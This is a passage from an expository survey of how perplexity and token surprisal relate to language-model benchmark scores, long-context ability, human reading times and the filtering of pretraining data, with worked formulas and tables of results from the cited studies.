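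On multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench Lite, the rank correlation between input perplexity and score ranged from −0.24 to 0.12, depending on the model and the number of worked examples. None of the similarity measures had a statistically significant correlation with scores after correction for multiple tests. Within each task, the questions Pythia answered correctly were no closer to documents in the Pile, by the embedding measure, than the questions it got wrong.

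Similarity did matter when the task stayed the same. The researchers had Pythia decide whether a post came from a forum about bicycles or one about theoretical computer science, then translated the posts into six other languages. Pythia did best in English, the main language of the Pile, and its accuracy tended to fall as they translated more of each post. But when they asked it whether each post had been written before or after noon, its accuracy was no better than chance, even though the text was just as familiar.

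Input perplexity reflects only the text, but a task's difficulty also depends on the question. This probably explains why Gonen and colleagues, who compared prompts within a task and so held difficulty constant, found a relationship between perplexity and performance, while Yauney and colleagues, who compared tasks of different difficulty, mostly did not. Yauney and colleagues also tested fewer than 20 BIG-bench tasks and no model above 7 billion parameters, so they could have missed a weak relationship.

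### Tokens that predict benchmark scores

Surprisal on particular words can also be used to compare models. Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild*, searched ordinary text for tokens whose surprisal predicts how well a model will do on a benchmark. They used 32 models and 89 benchmarks, most of them single subjects from MMLU or tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-bench tasks. They call the tokens chosen for a benchmark its "signature", and find them in three steps:

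1. **Measuring.** They took about 17 million tokens from RedPajama, each with up to 30 preceding words as context, and recorded every model's surprisal on each one.
2. **Screening.** For each benchmark, they scored every token by how closely the models' order by surprisal matched their order by benchmark score. They kept the 1 percent of tokens at each end of the scale, or roughly 340,000.
3. **Selecting.** They built a linear formula for the benchmark score by adding one token at a time, always the one that helped most, and stopped when another token no longer improved the formula enough. This left about 30 tokens per benchmark.

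The screening step uses a rank measure that other researchers developed for choosing training documents. If model *k* has benchmark score $y_k$ and ranks $r_k$th by surprisal on a token, with 1 the lowest, the token's score is

$$\gamma = \sum_{k<l} \text{sign}(y_k - y_l)\,(r_k - r_l)$$

Suppose three models score 50, 60 and 70 on a benchmark, and models with higher scores have lower surprisal on the token. The three pairs contribute −1, −2 and −1, so $\gamma$ is −4. If the order by surprisal were reversed, $\gamma$ would be +4. Tokens with negative $\gamma$ and tokens with positive $\gamma$ can both help predict scores, so the researchers kept both.

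#### Guarding against overfitting

With hundreds of thousands of candidate tokens and only 32 models, some tokens will match the benchmark scores by luck. The selection step limits this with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises a formula for each token it uses. For a linear formula with *k* tokens fitted to *n* models, the AIC is, up to a constant,

$$n \ln\left(\frac{\text{RSS}}{n}\right) + 2k$$

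where RSS is the sum of the squared errors. With 32 models, a new token improves the AIC if it cuts the squared error by about 6 percent. That is a low bar when there are so many candidates, and 31 tokens plus a constant could normally fit any 32 scores exactly. The fit to the original models is therefore weak evidence, and the results on models left out of the fit matter much more.

Wu and colleagues ran such tests on 27 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. When they left out one model at a time and predicted its scores, the average error was 7.6 percentage points, compared with 18.1 for guessing the average. This test is reliable only if the screening is repeated without the left-out model each time. In a stricter test, they used tokens derived from 27 models to predict the scores of two others, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon-RW-7B, with errors of 6.8 and 7.2 points.

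These results show that the signatures carry information, but the baseline is easy to beat. The models ranged from GPT-2 to Gemma 3 27B, so a prediction based on size alone might also do much better than predicting the average. Both held-out models were closely related to some of the 32. An error of 7 points is too large to choose between models of similar quality.

The researchers also checked whether a signature captures something specific to its benchmark. Using one task's signature to predict another's scores gave an average error of 22.3 points, larger than the error from guessing the average score.

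#### Tokens, passages and whole documents

Wu and colleagues also repeated the procedure with average surprisal over 30-word passages and over whole documents. The table gives the adjusted R², the share of the variation in scores that the formula explains, corrected for the number of predictors.

| Benchmark | Single tokens | 30-word passages | Whole documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
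| MBPP (coding) | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

Surprisal over whole documents gave the worst fit on all four benchmarks, and surprisal on single tokens gave the best on three. This supports the idea that averaging hides useful information, though some of the single-token advantage may be luck, because a corpus contains far more tokens than documents to choose from.

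#### Overlaps between benchmarks

To see whether two benchmarks test the same ability, the researchers put the models' surprisals on a common scale, averaged each model's surprisal over each signature, and correlated the averages across the 32 models. The average correlation was 0.285 between benchmarks for the same ability and 0.105 between benchmarks for different abilities. Mathematics and logic had a correlation of 0.21, while coding was the most separate ability. Less intuitively, the logic benchmarks overlapped with instruction following more than with each other, which suggests that they partly test whether a model can follow the format of the question.

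By contrast, the benchmark scores themselves were highly correlated in almost every case, especially between benchmarks with the same question format. Scores on MMLU history correlated more strongly with scores on MMLU chemistry than with those on another history benchmark. The signatures showed almost no effect of format.

The low correlations between signatures may not mean that the abilities are separate. Tokens chosen partly by luck would add noise, and each average mixes tokens that better models predict well with tokens they predict badly. Both would pull the correlations towards zero. The signatures are also hard to interpret. Signatures for knowledge benchmarks tended to come from text on the same subject, but signatures for abilities such as logical reasoning often consisted of numerals, punctuation-like symbols and linking words.

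### Words that depend on distant text

Long documents are the clearest case in which average perplexity hides how well a model predicts the relevant words. Developers often reported low perplexity on long texts as evidence that a model could use a long context. In *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared three models with context lengths above 100,000 tokens. They measured loss on 76,000-token pieces of 50 books and tested the models on summarising meetings, answering questions about stories, and finding one cat's name in a list of 3,200 owners and cats. They also scored LLaMA 2, which saw only the 4,000 tokens before each prediction.

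| Model | Loss (nats) | Summaries | Questions | Cat names found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaRN | 1.878 | 19.8 | 16.8 | 6.5% |
| LLaMA 2 (4,000 tokens) | 1.935 | – | – | – |
| LongLoRA | 2.002 | 21.5 | 18.4 | 48.5% |
| Yi | 2.069 | 20.5 | 14.5 | 38.0% |

YaRN had the lowest loss but found the fewest names, while LongLoRA did best on all three tasks. LLaMA 2 had a lower loss than two of the long-context models, even though it did not see the distant text. Hu and colleagues suggest that perplexity mainly reflects how well a model uses nearby words. Three models are too few to establish a general pattern. They also came from different developers, so their losses may not be strictly comparable.

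However, distant text helps models predict many tokens. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that doubling the context lowered the surprisal of more than 40 percent of tokens in almost all settings and raised it for fewer. This finding is consistent with Hu and colleagues' result if most of these gains are small.

#### Finding the key tokens

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, separated the tokens whose prediction depends on distant text from the rest. They began with LongEval, which tests whether a model can recall a number from a long list. Most of the answer repeats the question, and only the number depends on the list. For two models tested at a range of prompt lengths, perplexity on the number correlated strongly with accuracy, while perplexity on the other words hardly correlated with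 it.

Ordinary documents do not come with the important tokens marked, so the researchers used a reference model to find them. For each token $x_i$, they compared its probability given the whole preceding text with its probability given only a short stretch, such as the last 64 tokens:

$$\text{LSD}(x_i) = \ln p(x_i \mid \text{all earlier text}) - \ln p(x_i \mid \text{last } K \text{ tokens})$$

The long-short difference (LSD) is how much the distant text lowers a token's surprisal. If a name has a probability of 0.01 given the last 64 tokens and 0.6 given the whole document, its LSD is 4.1 nats. The researchers also required the token to be reasonably predictable with the full context, because a token whose probability rises from 0.000001 to 0.0001 has an LSD of 4.6 nats even though the model still cannot predict it. On LongEval, LSD alone identified the answer tokens with 85.6 percent accuracy,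 and adding the predictability requirement raised this to 98.2 percent.

LongPPL is the perplexity of the model under test on these key tokens only. LongPPL measured on government reports had a correlation of −0.96 with scores on LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks, while ordinary perplexity on the same reports had almost none.

The later *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) uses a local context of 4,096 tokens instead of 64, and only 1.42 percent of tokens qualify in government reports of about 33,000 tokens. If a model cut its surprisal on each of those tokens by 1 nat, making each one 2.7 times as probable, its average loss would fall by only 0.014 nats.

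#### A controlled test with 26 models

Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Cracks in the Foundation* that ordinary loss does not capture long-context ability. They trained 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same data with the same tokenizer, varying only small features of the architecture, then continued training each on longer texts. The models scored between 29.9 and 56.4 on HELMET, a long-context benchmark.

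Loss at the end of pretraining explained 29 percent of the variation in these scores, and loss after the extra training only 6 percent. Perplexity on 11 kinds of held-out text explained between almost none and 39 percent, with Wikipedia the best predictor. Academic papers and code, which seem more likely to need distant context, explained at most 20 percent. A count of how many of four architectural features a model had, such as sharing parts of the attention calculation to save memory, explained 67 percent. LongPPL, in contrast, correlated closely with HELMET.

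This result limits the earlier finding that models trained on the same data perform alike at equal loss, because these models shared their data and had similar losses. Perplexity may still be useful in narrower comparisons. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) cites experiments that support perplexity as a measure of long-context ability, alongside LongPPL.

#### Limits of choosing tokens

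LongPPL is useful only when the task depends on distant text. On short chains of written reasoning, *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.82 for ordinary perplexity, and 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL. LongPPL can also be unstable when a document has few key tokens, so *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) leaves out documents with fewer than ten. Veličković and colleagues note that scoring fewer tokens reduces the problem of averaging but does not remove the mismatch between confidence and accuracy.

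A few tokens can also dominate an average. If five tokens have surprisals of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 12 nats, the mean is 2.6 and the median is 0.3. *When Mean CE Fails* (2026) argues that the median can track a model's quality better when a few very surprising tokens drive the mean. The median would not help with long documents, though, because the rare key tokens barely affect it.

### Reading times and brain scans

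People usually take longer to read words that are harder to predict. Psychologists therefore use surprisal from language models to predict reading times, and a model does this well if its surprisal is high on the words that slow readers down. To test a model, researchers first predict reading times from simple features such as word length, then measure how much the prediction improves when they add surprisal.

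Early studies found that models with lower perplexity predicted reading times better, and Goodkind and Bicknell (2018) proposed that the relationship was linear. *Probabilistic Predictions of People Perusing* (Hao, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2020) tested this on eye-tracking data from ten people reading newspaper editorials. The relationship was linear for simple n-gram models trained on the same text, but not for neural networks trained on Wikipedia articles. Among four larger pretrained models, XLNet had the highest perplexity, 489, but the second-best fit to reading times. GPT-2 was the best on both measures, so these results weaken the relationship but don't reverse it. The models' vocabularies also differed, which makes their perplexities hard to compare.

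Hao and colleagues proposed replacing perplexity with the correlation between a model's surprisal and human surprisal, which they calculated from how often people guessed the next word correctly. This correlation was more consistently related to reading times than perplexity was across models with different vocabularies.

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, compared 17 decoder-only models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families on the same editorials and on ten stories read by 181 people. In each family, the smallest model had the highest perplexity but the best fit to reading times, and the fit got steadily worse as model size increased. The trend was statistically significant in five of the six combinations of family and dataset.

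Larger models' surprisal departs from human reading times mainly on names, other nouns and adjectives. Larger models predict these words much better than smaller models do, often with a surprisal more than 2 bits lower, but people still slow down on them. After "Elvis", for example, a large model gives "Presley" a very low surprisal, while readers take extra time over a famous name, possibly because it brings other associations to mind. Oh and Schuler suggest that large models learn such sequences from far more text than anyone could read, and may memorise some of them.

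The errors then spread to other words. Larger models have lower surprisals overall, so the regression assigns more reading time to each bit of surprisal. It therefore predicts reading times that are too long for words such as "could" and "should", whose surprisal is similar in large and small models.

Despite the reversal, a better language model is sometimes also a better model of reading. OPT models generally had lower perplexity than GPT-2 models of similar size and also fitted reading times better. The small models that earlier researchers trained from scratch generally fitted worse than the pretrained ones. Better prediction therefore seems to improve the fit at first and to worsen it once a model predicts some words better than people can.

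Brain scans show a similar pattern. Lin and Schuler (2025), in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, used the same 17 models to predict activity in the brain's language areas, measured by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow. One dataset came from 78 people listening to stories and the other from small groups reading short passages. Larger models gave a significantly worse fit on both datasets. The reading result is less secure because it was no longer significant when the researchers averaged the scans across participants.

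Lin and Schuler cite studies in which the internal representations of larger models predicted brain activity better than those of smaller models, the opposite of the trend for surprisal. Oh and Schuler advise researchers who use surprisal to include smaller models in their comparisons rather than automatically using the largest one available.

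## Filtering training text by its perplexity

Perplexity can show which of several models best predicts a given text. Developers also use it to choose training data, by scoring millions of documents with one reference model, a model that only scores text. This assumes that a document's perplexity under the reference model predicts how useful the document will be for training a different model.

### Resemblance and difficulty

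In the older form of the method, developers train an n-gram model on clean text such as Wikipedia, score web pages with it, and drop the pages with high perplexity because they least resemble the clean text. *Rethinking KenLM* (2024) lists six projects that used n-gram perplexity to remove low-quality web text. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) applies the idea to scanned documents, where character-recognition errors raise perplexity. In one version of the dataset, the developers kept French passages only if their perplexity was between 10 and 1,000, so they also dropped passages that were too easy to predict.

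*DataComp-LM* (2024), a benchmark for comparing training sets, tests a more modern perplexity filter. The researchers scored web pages with a 154-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, books and academic papers, then trained a one-billion-parameter model on the pages with low perplexity. It scored 29.0 on CORE, compared with 27.5 without the filter. CORE is an average over 22 tasks, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100. The score was 30.2 when the researchers instead chose pages with a simple classifier trained to recognise text resembling chatbot instructions and popular posts from a forum for simple explanations.

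In the newer form, the reference model learns from the same kind of text that it later scores. Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, describe perplexity of this kind as closer to a measure of a document's difficulty. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Split the collection at random into two parts and train the reference model on one of them.
2. Run the reference model over every document in the other part and record each document's perplexity.
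3. Rank the documents by perplexity.
4. Keep a chosen share *r* of them. The low band is the *r* with the lowest perplexity, the high band is the *r* with the highest, and the middle band runs from the percentile $50(1-r)$ to $50(1+r)$.
5. Train the final model on the kept documents, and a baseline model on unfiltered text for the same number of tokens.
6. Compare the two models on later tasks.

Suppose eight documents have perplexities of 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 21, 40 and 300, and the developer keeps half. The low band is 3 to 12, the middle band is 9 to 21, and the high band is 15 to 300.

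### Perplexity against other scores

Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, asked whether perplexity ranks documents better than more elaborate scores do. They started from 7.6 billion tokens of Common Crawl, from which they had already removed repetitive and toxic pages, and compared four ways of choosing what to keep:

- **Perplexity**, under reference models with 124 million to 52 billion parameters.
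- **EL2N**, the average distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct answer, which is 1 for the token that occurred and 0 for the rest. This distance cannot exceed about 1.41, so a single very surprising token cannot dominate the score as it can with perplexity.
- **Memorisation**, the share of the next 32 tokens that the reference model reproduces exactly after reading 32 tokens of a document.
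- **Random choice.**

For each score, they kept the lowest-, middle- or highest-scoring 10, 30, 50 or 70 percent of the text and trained a new 124-million-parameter model on each subset. Every model trained on 33 billion tokens in total, so models with less text repeated it more often.

Filtering by perplexity worked better than filtering by EL2N or memorisation. The best results came from keeping text in the middle band of perplexity, as measured by a 52-billion-parameter reference model. A new model trained on half the text had 0.97 percent lower perplexity on held-out web pages than one trained on all of it, and a model trained on 30 percent had 0.80 percent lower perplexity. Keeping the low band consistently gave the worst results, and those results got worse as the reference model grew. EL2N and memorisation never beat the unfiltered baseline and did about as well as choosing text at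 random.

A 0.97 percent fall in perplexity lowers loss by only about 0.01 nats, so the result is useful mainly because it shows that a model can do as well with far less text. The reference model was also more than 400 times the size of the model it helped to train. With a 124-million-parameter reference model, the best result was 2.2 percent worse than with the largest one, and therefore worse than with no filtering. A developer building the largest model yet has no larger model to score text with.

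Marion and colleagues also fine-tuned some of the models on six GLUE tasks. The models trained on the middle perplexity band beat the unfiltered model in 17 of 24 comparisons, mostly by a point or less. On two of the tasks, RTE and WNLI, the models scored close to chance (50 percent), so those comparisons provide little evidence. The study's main evidence is therefore loss on held-out text, which is a weak predictor of performance on later tasks when the training data varies.

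### A small reference model

Ankner and colleagues used a reference model with only 125 million parameters to choose training text for models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and judged the results mainly by how those models performed on later tasks. They worked with two collections. The Pile draws on 22 sources, and only 16 percent of it comes from general web pages. Dolma has seven sources, and 81 percent of it comes from Common Crawl.

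They tested the final models on 33 question-answering tasks and rescaled each accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100. On a four-option test, for example, an accuracy of 40 percent becomes 100 × (40 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 20. The table gives the average scores of the 1-billion-parameter models.

| Text kept | The Pile | Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 13.73 | 13.84 |
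| Half with the lowest perplexity | 9.56 | 12.96 |
| Middle half | 13.50 | 15.35 |
| Half with the highest perplexity | 15.62 | 14.52 |

The high-perplexity band worked best on the Pile, and the middle band worked best on Dolma. The middle band, which had done best in the earlier study, scored slightly lower than no filtering on the Pile. The choice of band mattered more than the share kept. Keeping 25, 50 or 75 percent of the best band beat the baseline on both collections.

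The researchers then used the best band for each collection to train 3-billion-parameter models. Filtering raised the score from 18.63 to 20.67 for models trained on the Pile and from 19.20 to 19.79 for those trained on Dolma. The filtered models reached the baseline's final score after about 69 percent of the training steps on the Pile and 88 percent on Dolma. The larger models are a fairer test because the researchers had picked the bands using the smaller models' scores on the same tasks. The gain on Dolma was 1.51 points for the smaller models and 0.59 for the larger ones.

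Filtering made the models' own perplexity worse. On held-out text from the original Pile, the 1-billion-parameter baseline had a perplexity of 7.83 and the filtered model 8.51, although the filtered model did better on the tasks. The same happened on Dolma, where perplexity rose from 13.53 to 14.33. A filtered model was trained on less of the kind of text that the filter discarded, so it predicts the original mixture less well. Document perplexity was useful for choosing the training text here, but choosing between the finished models by perplexity would have selected the one that did worse on the tasks. This probably explains why Marion and colleagues saw no benefit from small reference models.

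### What each band contains

Filtering for low perplexity selects text that repeats itself or that appeared many times in the reference model's training data. If a page repeats one 20-token sentence 50 times, and the first copy has a surprisal of 4 bits per token and the later copies 0.1 bits, the page averages 0.18 bits per token, a perplexity of 1.13. Standard wording also lowers perplexity. Marion and colleagues print nine samples to illustrate their largest reference model's ranking. Three are website terms of use, and two of those are versions of the same licence clause. A model learns little from such text after the first few examples.

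Garbled text, lists of unrelated words and random characters have high perplexity, but so do rare facts. If a page gives the height of a small hill as 4,817 feet and the reference model has no information about the hill, the digits have about the same surprisal as four random digits, roughly 13 bits. A model trained on the page could learn something from the height but nothing from random digits, even though their perplexity is about the same. Keeping only the middle band of perplexity often works best because it removes both boilerplate and noise, though it also removes some rare and valuable text.

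This account fits Dolma, which is mostly web pages, better than it fits the Pile, where perplexity also differs by source. Keeping the Pile's high band nearly doubled the share of general web text and cut the shares of medical papers, arXiv papers and GitHub code to a third or less of their original size. The papers and code must therefore lie mostly in the low half, probably because they follow strict conventions and the reference model had trained on plenty of both. The filter may have worked on the Pile partly by shifting the mixture towards web text, which suits tests of general knowledge and common sense. A developer could make that change without scoring any documents.

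After filtering, the 3-billion-parameter models' average scores rose, but their scores on the group of tasks that cover arithmetic, logic and algorithms fell. Scores on that group dropped from 4.88 to 2.91 for models trained on the Pile and from 4.40 to 3.30 for those trained on Dolma.

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, found the same trade-off in an independent test. They filtered 6 billion tokens of Dolma down to 3 billion, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each selection, and tested it on 20 tasks scored in the same way.

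| Filter | Average score | Arithmetic, logic and algorithms | Time to filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.78 | 13.22 | – |
| Classifier | 7.09 | 11.93 | 3.6 hours |
| Resemblance to books and Wikipedia | 7.56 | 12.67 | 4 hours |
| Middle perplexity band | 8.22 | 7.91 | 216 GPU hours |
| Word frequency | 9.20 | 11.13 | 0.25 hours |

The perplexity filter raised the average by 2.4 points but gave the worst score on arithmetic, logic and algorithms. With a 137-million-parameter model, the perplexity filter raised the average by only 0.3 points, and both the classifier and the resemblance filter did better.

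Seo and colleagues proposed the word-frequency filter themselves, so a neutral test might be less favourable to it. The filter counts how often each token occurs in the collection, computes the mean and spread of these frequencies within each document, and removes documents far from the median on either measure. Nearly half of the documents in the outer 10 percent by mean frequency were also in the outer 10 percent by perplexity. The filter ignores word order, so its success suggests that much of the benefit of a perplexity filter comes from removing documents with an unusual mix of words.

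### Perplexity and measured influence in code

A filter's effect on the finished model reveals little about which documents helped. Xing, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection*, measured the effect of individual samples of code directly. They trained a model with about a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of code, then gave it one further training step on a single sample *x*. The sample's influence is the resulting fall in loss on a set of correct solutions to programming tasks:

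$$I(x) = L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}$$

A positive value means that the sample helped. To check that loss on the solutions was a reasonable stand-in for performance, the researchers compared it with scores on seven tasks at 20 checkpoints. The rank correlations between lower loss and higher scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.96, compared with 0.25 to 0.54 for loss on held-out code from the training collection. Further training on the most influential half of a set of samples also generally gave better results than training on the least influential half.

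Xing and colleagues then grouped 20,000 samples in ten programming languages by their perplexity. The average influence of most groups lay between −0.0004 and 0. Individual samples varied far more, with standard deviations between about 0.0004 and 0.0024 depending on the language and the task. Perplexity therefore hardly separated helpful samples from harmful ones. What pattern there was changed with the task:

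- On a test of Java programming, influence was lowest at middling perplexity.
- On DS-1000, a test of data-science code, influence was highest at middling perplexity.
- On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, influence rose steadily with perplexity.

A fixed score per document could not have matched these results, because a sample's influence changed with the stage of training and the task. The ranking of samples by influence after 20 billion tokens of training had a correlation of only 0.26 with the ranking after 100 billion. Samples that helped on DS-1000 tended to hurt performance on the Java and C++ versions of another test. Methods that select text whose loss correlates with benchmark scores across many models at least take the task into account.

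The study did not train a model on code filtered by perplexity, and tiny differences per sample could add up over billions of samples. Seo and colleagues ran that test on 6 billion tokens of GitHub files. Filtering raised the average score from 9.51 to 11.21 for their 1.5-billion-parameter model but lowered it from 10.15 to 9.82 for their 137-million-parameter model. Together, the two studies give little reason to expect a reliable gain from filtering code this way.

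### A corpus that is already curated

Filters have less to remove from a corpus that has already been cleaned. In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of choosing 2.6 percent of the documents in ClimbMix, a 400-billion-token corpus that NVIDIA had built by grouping web documents, scoring them with reference models and adjusting the share of each group. One method chose documents from a middle band of perplexity, measured with a 500-million-parameter Qwen model, and another chose documents at random. Ankner and colleagues' results favour the middle band for web text.

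| Model size | Bits per byte, random | Bits per byte, middle band | CORE, random | CORE, middle band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.948 | 0.961 | 10.4 | 9.3 |
| 286 million | 0.848 | 0.864 | 14.0 | 14.5 |
| 537 million | 0.781 | 0.798 | 20.5 | 19.3 |
| 897 million | 0.735 | 0.755 | 23.6 | 22.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.706 | 0.727 | 26.1 | 25.4 |

The filtered models predicted held-out text worse at every size, and the gap grew from 1.3 to 3.0 percent. The held-out text came from unfiltered ClimbMix, which puts any filter at a disadvantage. CORE is a fairer test, and the filter did worse than random choice on it at four of the five sizes. The differences are about a point, and repeated runs of the same setting often varied by half a point or more, so this is good evidence that the filter did not help but only weak evidence that it did harm. The classifier from *DataComp-LM* also did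 worse than random choice on CORE at the four larger sizes, so the problem was not specific to perplexity.

Perplexity was still useful in combination with other measures. Meng and colleagues had three AI models write and test 600 selection programs, and 599 of them used perplexity, always together with at least one other feature. The program that gave the lowest bits per byte in the search weights a document's credit for low perplexity by how varied its word sequences are, from 0 for the most repetitive documents to 1 for the most varied. This stops the program from choosing boilerplate. It also takes a third of the documents at random to keep the selection broad. The programs' gains over random choice on CORE were not statistically significant.

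### When the filter adds nothing

The benefit also depends on how long the model trains and how much text is available. When Ankner and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on five times as many tokens as in their main experiment, the gain from filtering fell from 1.51 points to 0.84 on Dolma and from 1.89 to 1.74 on the Pile. When text was scarce, filtering helped only if the number of training tokens equaled at most two passes through the original collection, which is four passes through the filtered half.

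In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a small sample of Common Crawl until more computation hardly helped. They compared the raw sample with five filtered versions, which kept between 2 and 50 percent of the text. The filters remove much of the same material as a perplexity filter, such as repetitive pages and text in other languages, though none of them was a perplexity filter. For a model with 15 million parameters, most of the filters gave a lower loss than the raw text did. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the raw text gave the lowest loss after enough passes. Measuring loss tends to undervalue filtering, though the researchers measured it on three collections other than the raw sample.

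They also added documents made of random letters to the training text. This hurt the performance of small models, but the damage shrank as the models grew. The result suggests that noise does harm mainly by using up computation, and that filtering helps most when a developer has only enough computation to train on part of the available text. Mohri and colleagues estimate that leaving the 240 trillion Common Crawl tokens in their source collection unfiltered may become the best choice once training uses around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, far more than developers have used so far.

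A developer with more raw web text than they have the compute to train on can benefit from a perplexity filter. They have to find the right perplexity band by experiment, but a small experiment may be enough, because the bands that Ankner and colleagues chose with 1-billion-parameter models also helped at 3 billion parameters. The experiment should compare the filter with a random sample and with a classifier or word-frequency filter that takes little compute. It should also test mathematics and code, where perplexity filtering has hurt performance most.

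## Selecting training text whose loss tracks benchmark scores

A perplexity filter ranks documents with a single reference model, regardless of the tasks the finished model will face. Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, proposed a rule that takes those tasks into account. They compared the losses of many public models on many websites, found the sites where models with lower loss also had higher benchmark scores, and trained new models on text from those sites. Such a correlation could exist even if a site's text taught a model nothing useful, and training on the text is a way to test whether it does.

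### A table of 90 models and 9,841 domains

The 90 models came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. The text came from 9,841 web domains, such as wikipedia.org. Because the models use different tokenizers, the researchers measured loss in bits per byte. In their table of 885,690 entries, $x_{ij}$ is the loss of model *i* on a sample of text from domain *j*. Each model also has a benchmark score $y_i$, which can be its accuracy on one test or an average over several. Public leaderboards already list many such scores, so the researchers only had to run existing models over the text, not train new ones.

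### The single-index model and Proposition 1

The difficulty is to connect 9,841 losses to one score with only 90 models. An ordinary regression would have far more unknown weights than data points, and endlessly many sets of weights would fit perfectly. Thrush and colleagues therefore assume a single-index model, in which the losses affect the score only through one weighted sum:

$$y_i = f\left(\sum_j \theta^*_j x_{ij} + \epsilon_i\right)$$

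Here $\theta^*_j$ is the unknown weight of domain *j* and $\epsilon_i$ is random noise. The function *f* is also unknown, but it always falls as its input rises, since a higher loss should mean a lower score. It need not be linear, so it can be nearly flat where models are too weak for the task and steep where they begin to improve.

Proposition 1 says what the weights are good for. Suppose that none of them is negative, and scale them to add up to 1. They then describe a mixture of text in which domain *j* supplies a share $\theta^*_j$, and the weighted sum is a model's expected loss on that mixture. Among any set $\mathcal{X}$ of models that obey the single-index model, with noise that does not depend on the losses, the model with the lowest expected loss on the mixture also has the highest expected score:

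$$\arg\min_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \sum_j \theta^*_j x_j \;=\; \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[f\left(\sum_j \theta^*_j x_j + \epsilon\right)\right]$$

Because *f* is always decreasing, a smaller sum gives a higher score for every value of the noise, and therefore a higher score on average.

The proposition suggests training on the mixture, since training lowers a model's loss on the text it trains on. But the proof only compares models with given losses and doesn't show how best to reach those losses. With a fixed budget, training on some other text might lower the loss on the mixture faster. This approach also assumes that the same weights and the same *f* apply to the new model as to the 90 models in the table, although none of them trained on this mixture. If some of the true weights are negative, no mixture of text corresponds to them.

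### Ranking domains without knowing the weights

The researchers do not estimate $\theta^*$ directly. They give each domain the rank-based score that Wu and colleagues later applied to single tokens:

$$\gamma_j = \sum_{k<l} \text{sign}(y_k - y_l)\,(r_{kj} - r_{lj})$$

The rank $r_{kj}$ is model *k*'s position by loss on domain *j*, counting from 1 for the model with the highest loss. A positive $\gamma_j$ means that models with lower loss on the domain tend to score higher.

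Ranks have two advantages here. The order of the scores does not depend on the shape of *f*, so the researchers never need to know it, and one freakishly high loss can move a model by only a few places. There is also a theoretical justification. Suppose the losses on different domains are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, the noise is normal with variance $\sigma^2$, and the weights are scaled so that their squares add up to 1. If the ranks are divided by the number of models and the sum is averaged over all pairs, then for a large number of models

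$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma_j] = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\left(\frac{\theta^*_j}{2\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

The right-hand side increases with $\theta^*_j$, so ranking the domains by $\gamma$ also ranks them by weight, apart from sampling error. More noise shrinks every value towards zero but does not change their order.

The independence assumption is false for real models. A large model usually predicts recipes, news and legal opinions all better than a small one, so losses on different domains tend to fall together as models get larger.

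The selection rule adds all the text from the domain with the highest $\gamma$, then the next highest, and so on until it reaches the token budget. In a second version, the researchers train a simple text classifier to distinguish pages in the chosen domains from the rest, then use it to select individual pages from the whole collection, which can include good pages from rejected domains.

### Three models and two domains

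Take three models, P, Q and R, and two domains, an encyclopedia and a shopping site. All the figures are invented.

| Model | Benchmark score | Encyclopedia (bits per byte) | Rank | Shopping site (bits per byte) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.50 | 3 |
| Q | 50 | 0.70 | 2 | 0.55 | 1 |
| R | 70 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.52 | 2 |

For the encyclopedia, the pair P and Q contributes −1 × (1 − 2) = 1, P and R contribute 2, and Q and R contribute 1, so $\gamma = 4$, the highest value possible with three models. For the shopping site, the pairs contribute −2, −1 and 1, so $\gamma = -2$. If the encyclopedia has 6 billion tokens and the budget is 5 billion, the rule selects all 5 billion from the encyclopedia.

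A filter that keeps text with low perplexity would have chosen the opposite, because all three models find the shopping site easier to predict.

Suppose the true weights are 0.75 for the encyclopedia and 0.25 for the shopping site. The weighted losses are then 0.725 for P, 0.663 for Q and 0.580 for R, so R has the lowest loss on the mixture and the highest score, as Proposition 1 requires. But any weight above one third on the encyclopedia would put the models in the same order, so three models are too few to determine the weights. Because 90 models are also too few to determine 9,841 weights, the method estimates only their order.

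### Training runs with the selected text

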